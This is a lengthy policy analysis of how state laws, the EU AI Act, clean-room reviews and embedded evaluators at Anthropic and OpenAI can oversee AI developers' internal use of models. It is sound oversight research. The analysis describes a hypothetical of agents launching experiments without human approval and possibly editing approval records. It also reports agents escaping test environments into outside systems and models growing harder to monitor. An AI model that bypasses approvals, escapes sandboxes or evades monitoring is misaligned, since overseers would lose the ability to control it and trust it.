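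The law's definition of catastrophic risk makes this omission easy. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The last category comes closest to covering the missing approvals, but much automated AI research would be done by agents that run experiments because their managers let them, which is not evading control.

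The framework gives the state a better chance of acting. All three laws penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the developer's framework had promised that a person would approve every training experiment, the 65 launches would be violations, even though no state bans AI-automated research. However, the developer decides what to promise, and it can withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against making such a specific promise.

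Quarterly reports are also slow. A developer that began using a new model on day three of a 14-day wait might not have to file its next summary for almost three months, and by then the model's successor could be well into training.

### What a full report would contain

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a template for these reports that goes well beyond the legal minimum in several respects. But many of its recommendations come from assessments that developers such as Anthropic have already published.

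The template asks the developer to make a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. It considers harm from the model acting on its own initiative and harm from a malicious employee. For each, the developer presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity. For the model acting alone, this would include:

- **Means:** how well the model does AI research and software engineering, and how much of its reasoning people can read
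- **Motive:** how it behaves when it appears to have an unmonitored chance to misbehave, and any misconduct seen in ordinary work
- **Opportunity:** its permissions, the systems that monitor it, and the results of attempts to defeat them

The report would also include measures of AI's role in the developer's research. Some overlap with those that Chan and colleagues proposed, but others are more direct. One compares the computing power used for experiments that people designed and coded with that used for experiments that AI systems designed and coded. Another is the share of software tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can solve.

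Suppose the hypothetical developer reported that AI systems had designed experiments that used 70% of its research computing. An official would then have a good reason to ask how 50 hours of managers' time had been enough to review them all, a question that a summary mentioning only mass casualties would not prompt. The report would not prove that any approval was missing, since a manager can approve an experiment that an AI system designed.

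Under the guide, reports would also arrive sooner. A developer would update its safety case within 14 days if a new internal system was riskier than anything it had released and undermined the previous case. This could happen because the system was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or reasoned in a form that people can't read. Developers would still report quarterly, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

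The template has useful rules against selective reporting. The developer must present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain why it left out any recommended type of evidence. A technical annex gives the prompts, software and scoring rules for each test, so that an expert could check whether the test was fair. Details of staff vetting and access controls go in a separate confidential annex because a malicious employee could exploit them.

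Developers following the guide could redact public summaries but would give the regulator a version as complete as reasonably possible. That would make the regulator's archive more useful for oversight but also more valuable to steal. Even in the full report, the developer would be describing its own practices, and it would not have to include the log that shows the 65 late or missing approvals.

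### Whether the offices can ask for more

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the records behind a summary. New York's office has broader powers because it can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The law's examples are modest, such as information after an incident, but the list is not exhaustive. The office could try to require figures on human approval of experiments, though a developer might argue in court that the rule went too far. In Illinois, the auditor may examine underlying records when they are reasonably necessary for the audit, but the audit tests compliance with that state's law, which does not require human approval of experiments.

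As the law firm Akerman puts it, California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks.

Five developers filing quarterly would produce 20 summaries a year, which one analyst could read. Judging whether a developer has run the right tests or chosen a misleading measure is much harder, because it requires an understanding of frontier training. None of the three laws requires the receiving office to employ someone with that understanding, though Illinois does require its auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

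Funding may affect whether the state offices can hire AI specialists. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. California's SB 53 has no such fee and did not itself appropriate money, though the state can fund the work in other ways. California's Office of Emergency Services also handles disasters, so hiring AI specialists will have to compete with its other priorities. An office with only a few experts might do best to review one developer's evidence in depth each quarter instead of lightly checking everyone's.

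### Whether redaction defeats the laws

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, September 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argued that trade secret exemptions could stop these laws from working. The article was about draft bills in four states. Almost anything inside an AI company might qualify as a trade secret, including research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work.

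Hattingh gives the example of a new safety test that a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer might legally redact the entire test from its public framework, and outsiders could not then judge whether the test was any good. He also worries that developers will redact material with a weak claim to secrecy because nobody is likely to challenge them.

Hattingh proposes that developers should not be able to use trade secrecy to hide information that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks. He also wants developers to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the company's side. Companies already face such challenges under federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some states' fracking rules. Hattingh adds that without such a limit, developers may come to expect permanent secrecy, which would strengthen later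 takings claims.

California, New York and Illinois adopted neither proposal. The New York and Illinois drafts he criticised would have let the attorney general request an unredacted framework, but the enacted versions contain no such power. New York also cut its maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original limits as $10 million and $30 million.

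Defenders of the laws can reply that the state also receives confidential summaries, and that the permission to redact trade secrets applies to published documents. This is a good answer to the complaint about redaction, but a summary is a poor substitute for an unredacted document. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. If it leaves a fact out of a confidential summary, the state sees no redaction to question, and the retention rule doesn't cover the underlying records.

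The duty to justify redactions helps a little, because a reader who sees "We removed two paragraphs describing an unpublished training method" at least knows what is missing. But the laws set no standard for an adequate justification, and a developer can keep its justification vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

Penalties for false statements could be a stronger safeguard, but the fines alone would not deter much. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Illinois's limits match New York's. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a first false statement had a 10% chance of being detected, the expected penalty would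 be at most $100,000. A company would also have to consider its reputation and the possibility of several violations.

Employees could make violations more likely to be detected. California and Illinois protect staff who report violations of these laws, or serious dangers, to the attorney general. However, the new protections cover only people responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an unapproved training run may not be one of them, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

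### Federal pressure on the state laws

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. State lawmakers told Capitol News Illinois that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market and so create a de facto national standard. That claim is reasonable for products, since a developer is unlikely to give up so many customers, but less convincing for internal research. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a model that never leaves its developer's data centres in another state could fall outside it.

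The federal government could also weaken the state laws. IAPP describes a White House executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down, and Congress could override all three. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The state laws allow federal standards to replace some or all of their requirements. In California and New York, a developer could meet an approved federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, but it would still have to send the state its internal-use summaries. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole law, but only if the standard also required independent audits.

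## The European Commission's powers of access and its duty of secrecy

Unlike California's office, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, can demand a developer's records. It can also demand source code and access to the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which include the frontier models sold in Europe.

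The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web.

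### From a request for documents to a decision

More people may read a developer's secrets at each stage of the procedure.

| Stage | What happens | Who may read the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and information requests | The developer hands over technical documentation and answers questions | Commission staff |
| Evaluation | The Commission tests the model and may inspect its code | Commission staff and the outside experts they appoint |
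| Preliminary findings | The Commission sets out its accusations, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply | The same people |
| Access to the file | The accused developer examines the evidence, which may include documents from rivals | The accused developer's outside lawyers and experts |
| Decision | The Commission may impose a fine | Nobody new, if the Commission removes the secrets before publishing |

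On request, a frontier developer must supply documentation that covers the model's architecture, its training methods and the reasons for its main design choices. The Commission can therefore get much of the training recipe at the first stage, but it learns little from this documentation about who approved an experiment.

The Code of Practice covers research practices more directly. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to send the AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models before putting that model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

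A vague sentence about agents that "help researchers run experiments" might satisfy that duty. The report is also not due until the model goes on sale, and by then the developer may have used the model for months to work on its successor.

The Commission can follow up with a formal request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

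Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a model if the answers to its information requests were insufficient to check compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures.

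### Access at every level open to employees

Article 92 mentions source code but leaves most of the practical details to a further law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. The Commission must request access that suits the aims of the evaluation, but that access may include:

- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
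- the means to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission must specify the components it wants, the conditions of access and the deadline.

Employee-level access would let evaluators test the internal version of a model and the controls around it. An evaluator investigating the 65 unapproved experiments in the earlier example could use a researcher's account to ask an agent to launch a harmless experiment without approval. This would show whether the approval system stopped it, without revealing any recipe.

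Access to model weights carries the greatest risk. The regulation does not specify whether evaluators must work on the developer's machines or may take a copy of the weights. The Commission could decide this in the conditions of each request, and a developer would have good reason to press for keeping the work on its own machines.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

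This protects the test questions, since a developer that kept them could train its next model to pass. It also hides what the inquiry is looking for, which a developer could otherwise infer from the evaluators' questions.

But developers use the same logs to detect theft. Without them, a developer might not notice an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password to copy its source code. It also could not determine later what the intruder had taken, or show whether a leaked method had escaped through the evaluation.

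Switching off logs can also make the Commission's tests less safe. If a developer's monitoring depends on those logs, the developer may be slower to notice an agent escaping during a test. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise. A developer could stop recording questions and answers but keep recording connection times and the volume of data leaving its servers. The Commission could keep a full log itself and hand it over if a breach occurred. The regulation requires neither arrangement, so a developer would have to negotiate for either one each time.

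### What Article 78 requires of officials and experts

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

That last condition may take a long time to be met. The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years. At the invented leak rate of 2% a year used earlier, a file that stays with the Commission for ten years has an 18% chance of leaking. The Commission is itself a target, and disabled several of its applications after a cyber incident this autumn, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacurile cibernetice se înmulțesc la nivel global*.

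Article 78 takes its exceptions from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. They cover freedom of expression, the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest, workers' disclosures to their representatives, and the protection of other legitimate interests that the law recognises. An engineer who reported illegal conduct to the AI Office could therefore have a defence against a trade secret claim. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for such reports and may interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

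Outside experts, like officials, must limit what they collect, guard it and delete it. The secrecy clause in the EU's founding treaties also binds them, even after they leave their posts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their security arrangements, and it may dismiss an expert who lets these lapse.

The test of independence could be harder to meet. The Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company, and any contracts with the developer or its rivals over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who can test frontier models learned how by working with frontier developers, so a strict reading would exclude much of the available talent. However, the regulation does not make such ties an automatic bar. A developer can object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified.

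### One disputed passage

Competitors come closest to seeing a developer's secrets when the European Commission uses evidence from one company to accuse another. The accused company has a right to see the evidence against it. The Commission's regulation therefore lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the whole unredacted file, while the company itself gets redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the findings.

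Suppose the Commission accuses a fictional developer, Alder, of failing to control its research agents. Its file includes a reply from a rival, Birch, with this passage:

> An agent may change the flagship model's training only after the head of training signs off. In May, one such change removed repeated web pages after the first third of training and reduced computing by 9%.

Birch claims that both sentences are secret. The dispute could run as follows, ignoring weekends:

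| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Commission asks Birch to mark and justify its secrets within ten days, a deadline of the Commission's choosing |
| 10 | Birch claims both sentences and supplies a redacted copy, with a short description of what it removed |
| 15 | The Commission accepts the claim for the recipe but tells Birch that it intends to disclose the approval rule |
| 22 | Birch objects on the last day of the week allowed |
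| 30 | The Commission notifies Birch of a reasoned decision to disclose the approval rule |
| 37 | The Commission may now disclose it |

If Birch had ignored the first deadline, the Commission could have treated both sentences as non-confidential and shared them. After the decision on day 30, Birch has only a week to ask the EU's General Court to suspend disclosure. The glass maker Pilkington won a suspension order in 2013 to stop the Commission from publishing commercial details in a cartel case.

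The timetable could also hurt Alder. If the Commission sent its preliminary findings on day 15 and allowed the minimum 21 days, Alder's time to reply would end on day 36, one day before its staff could read the approval rule. Alder would have to ask for an extension.

Alder's outside experts would normally see the recipe as well. Birch could ask the Commission to withhold it even from them. The regulation allows this in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm outweighs the document's importance to the defence. Birch would have a strong case, because a method for cleaning training data is irrelevant to whether Alder controlled its agents.

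Otherwise Birch has to rely on the promises of the experts, who may use the documents only for these proceedings and related ones. The regulation does not forbid an expert from taking a job with Alder or another company in the same market, but the expert must tell the Commission about any such job taken during the investigation or in the three years afterwards. Three years is at least a sensible period, because by the earlier estimate even a tenfold saving in computing is worth about two years of progress.

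### Research that never becomes a product

Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say that the rules do not cover the research phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes him as saying the Commission can act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

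The Act leaves room to dispute whether its duties cover a model used only for internal research. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. But its preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, if people's rights are unaffected. A developer could argue that its research model fits this description, and the Commission could reply that a model used to build the next product is essential to providing it.

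The Commission's power to ask about a model used internally probably depends on whether the model, or something built with it, reaches Europe. If a developer sells the same model in Europe, the Commission can ask about the risks of using it internally. If the developer keeps the model to itself but uses it to build a product for Europe, the Commission can at least ask how that product was developed. If neither the model nor its successors reach Europe, the model seems to fall outside the Commission's powers unless it escapes and does damage there.

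Regnier's test would not cover the 65 unapproved experiments, because the agents did not escape or harm anyone. The Act also does not require a person to approve experiments.

A more basic limitation is that Article 92, the Commission's most intrusive power, provides for the evaluation of a model, so it is poorly suited to finding out how a developer runs its research. Approval records and transcripts of past work are company records, and the Commission would have a better claim to them under Article 91, as information it needs to check that the developer assessed its risks.

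### Trade secrecy as a claim to review

A developer can't refuse to answer the Commission merely by calling the information a trade secret. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that secrecy under EU law is a claim that an independent authority must review. They read Article 78 as restricting what authorities may pass on without cancelling the developer's duty to disclose.

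They rely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a person wanted to know how a company had calculated a credit score, and the company claimed that this was a trade secret. The Court held that the company must at least show the disputed information to an authority or court, which would weigh the interests in that case. In *Antea Polska* (2022), which concerned public contracts, the Court held that authorities must examine a bidder's claim that information is secret rather than simply accept it, and should disclose the essential content of the information in a neutral form where possible.

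Margoni and King derive three principles for the AI Act from these cases. Secrecy gives no automatic exemption, an authority must check each claim and give reasons for its decision, and outsiders must get an account they can understand even when a claim succeeds. They also propose a public register of anonymised rulings so that companies learn which claims fail.

Margoni and King's article is mainly about the summaries of training data that developers must publish, and the two judgments protect individuals and losing bidders, not the public's interest in safe research. The principles still fit a dispute like Birch's, where the Commission examined the sentences separately. Margoni and King also note that European courts routinely reject claims that "all company information" is secret. Similarly, the California judge wanted xAI to identify its secrets. A method for selecting training data would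 be much more likely to be protected than a list of public datasets.

Trade agreements could give a developer another argument against handing over source code. The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom forbid each side, with some exceptions, to demand source code owned by the other side's companies. Both exempt orders from courts and competition authorities, but the AI Office is neither. The UK agreement also exempts regulators that protect users' safety online, but that exemption might not cover a research model with no outside users. The EU's later agreement with New Zealand expressly preserves regulators' access for inspections and enforcement.

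These clauses probably don't narrow the Commission's access much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are American, and the EU has no comparable agreement with the United States. Companies can't sue under the EU's agreements with Japan and Britain, so a government would have to complain on their behalf. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Britain would first have to show that a British company owned the code. Even a successful complaint about source code might not cover weights, approval records or answers to questions.

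American export controls have been a bigger obstacle. According to The New Indian Express, they helped delay the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

### What the Commission has done since August

Before August, the Commission relied on AI companies to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it. Regnier gave no specifics when asked how the Commission would keep the models secure. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June.

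The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In September the Commission said it was building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

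OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said on 9 November that the developers had answered the first requests and that her staff were analysing the replies.

Virkkunen also revealed that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture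 and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A full answer might reveal how much of a model's reasoning no longer appears in text. On 16 November the AI Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of technical developments, including AI's role in AI research.

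By late November the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation of a frontier model or any fine under these powers. Staffing may be one reason, since the AI Office has only about 125 employees for all its work. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to develop its own way to check what developers report about their computing use, because the Act's most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations.

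## Clean-room review and evaluators working inside developers

A regulator that does not want to rely on a developer's declarations can send someone to read the records. In a clean-room review, named outsiders see secret material under fixed conditions and may disclose only agreed kinds of conclusions.

Take the hypothetical developer whose AI agents launched 65 of 3,000 training experiments without a manager's prior approval. A clean-room review of its records might run as follows:

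1. The regulator and the developer agree on two reviewers, after checking who else they have worked for.
2. The reviewers read the launch and approval records at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection.
3. They may take handwritten notes but may not photograph or copy anything.
4. A lawyer who has promised secrecy reads their report before it leaves and removes any description of a training method.
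5. For a year afterwards, the reviewers do not work for another frontier developer.

The reviewers would report that 40 experiments had no approval and 25 had a late one, which is useless to a rival. Unexpected findings are harder to handle. If the agreed conclusions covered only the number of approvals, reviewers who noticed that an agent had edited the approval records would need permission to report it. A regulator would therefore do better to agree on what reviewers may not disclose, such as recipes, than to list the findings they may disclose.

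### Clean teams in merger review

Two competitors that plan to merge need to see each other's prices, costs and customer contracts to work out what the deal is worth. But until the deal closes, competition law limits what they may show each other. They often appoint a clean team, which usually consists of outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with retired employees or staff who have no role in pricing or sales.

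The team reads the raw files in a separate online data room and gives executives only totals and ranges. An executive might learn that joint purchasing would save 4% to 6%, but not what the other company pays a particular supplier. Competition lawyers check each report before executives see it. Employees on the team commonly agree to stay out of pricing and sales jobs for months, or even a year or two, if the deal collapses.

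Executives can bypass a clean team by getting the information directly. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million (EU courts later reduced the amount) for acting as the owner of PT Portugal before it had permission to buy the company. Altice's conduct included receiving detailed commercial information about PT Portugal without a confidentiality agreement. Small companies may have no one suitable for a clean team, because the only person who understands the prices may also set them. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because many of the people who can interpret a training log have worked for a developer or would like to.

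Both merging companies also want the deal, so they have a reason to give the clean team what it needs. A developer under inspection has much less reason to help.

### Source-code inspection in litigation

Lawsuits are a closer comparison, because the owner of the secrets is an unwilling host. In a patent case, a company may have to show its source code to experts working for a rival. The federal court for northern California, whose district includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model order with the usual terms:

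- The code sits on a secured computer in a secured room, without internet access.
- The experts may not copy it to any device, but may ask for paper copies of the limited portions they need for court papers.
- The owner may watch the experts, but only to make sure that they do not copy or transmit the code.
- The owner learns who the experts are and whom they have worked for, and may object to them.
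- People who have read the other side's technical secrets may not help to obtain patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

The last rule exists because even honest people find it hard to ignore what they know, as a federal appeals court remarked in *FTC v. Exxon* (1980).

These arrangements can fail when someone doesn't fully redact a report before sending it out. During the patent fight between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm sent its client an expert report in which it had accidentally left some terms of Apple's licence with Nokia unredacted. The report reached dozens of Samsung employees, and a judge ordered the firm to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs.

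Another weakness is that the host controls the equipment. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times had experts search training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from one of these machines, but said they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspaper had requested, and said it did not believe any files were lost. Inspectors should keep a copy of their working notes where the developer can't delete it, even if the evidence itself has to stay on the developer's machines.

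In both lawsuits, the parties could take disputes to a judge who could order more access or punish a breach. AI evaluators working under contract usually have no one with those powers to turn to.

### What the companies promised in September

Developers have recently begun to accept embedded evaluators, who stay for weeks or months and see much more than one set of records. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring them into Anthropic. According to Reuters, he said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge. He spoke of "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

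OpenAI then published a document on what outside assessors should do, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI asks them to examine its safety cases for training and internal deployment as well as release, and to check whether staff followed the conditions in those cases. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

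On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that one measure encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Because the accord does not specify how the reviews should work, a company could satisfy it by letting an auditor test a finished model for a week.

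### Bargaining over the terms

In September, the evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories call for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to the laboratories and be protected from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

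Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the proposals under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

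Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, it said, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

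The model court order also allows observers, but it restricts what they may watch for. An AI developer's observer who could see what an evaluator was reading would learn which records looked suspicious, and few employees would criticise their managers with a colleague from the legal department in the room. A regulator could accept an observer who watches for copying while the reviewers read files, and exclude observers from interviews.

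Barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would reduce the risk that they accidentally pass on a secret. But if the bar applied to whole organisations, it would quickly exhaust the supply of evaluators. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and there are only a handful of comparable groups. Applying the bar to individuals instead would give much of the protection while leaving more evaluators available.

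### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. According to Reuters, it has three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's.

METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

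Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits to the six METR evaluators working inside Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

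Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR did this in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk (METR, 2026), where it examined five redactions and judged that revealing the material would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much.

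Newer partners start in lower tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The consultancy Accenture and its AI business Faculty are also due to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, though the terms are still at an early stage. Anthropic said it was also talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

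It is reasonable to give an unfamiliar organisation less access until it has shown that it can keep a secret. But Anthropic decides who moves up a tier, so a first-tier evaluator that wants more access has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Each has a separate task:

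- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give it away.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
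- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception in its models.
- **Goodfire**, which analyses the internal workings of neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is rather different from the other three firms' and more like a specialist contractor's than an inspector's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

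*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo disclosed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

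Apollo has a stricter rule for anything it learns from conversations with employees. It can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it would make human approval of experiments harder to check. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers approve experiments without reading the proposals. The launch and approval records would look normal, so Apollo would need transcripts to confirm the claim. If it had no access to them and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

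Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms one assessor works under. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and many transcripts from past training and tests. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

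Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the committee, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will read them. But AI-automated research can take place largely on internal-only models, and the public would learn nothing about those from Transluce's report.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR in the top tier; SecureBio in the lowest; Accenture at an early stage | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
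| Access | For METR, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Models, data and records selected for each task |
| What is off limits | For METR, customer data, legally privileged material and, with possible exceptions, model architecture | Material that OpenAI does not approve for the task |
| What employees say | METR may receive information as a colleague would | Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof before publishing it |
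| Control of publication | No veto over METR, but redactions in set categories; SecureBio needs approval | Redactions of confidential information; no published results on internal-only models from Transluce |
| Public comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo and Transluce may say how they affected their conclusions |
| Money | METR says it takes none from large laboratories; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |

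### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

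Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes other limits. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms the article cites come from the assessors and OpenAI.

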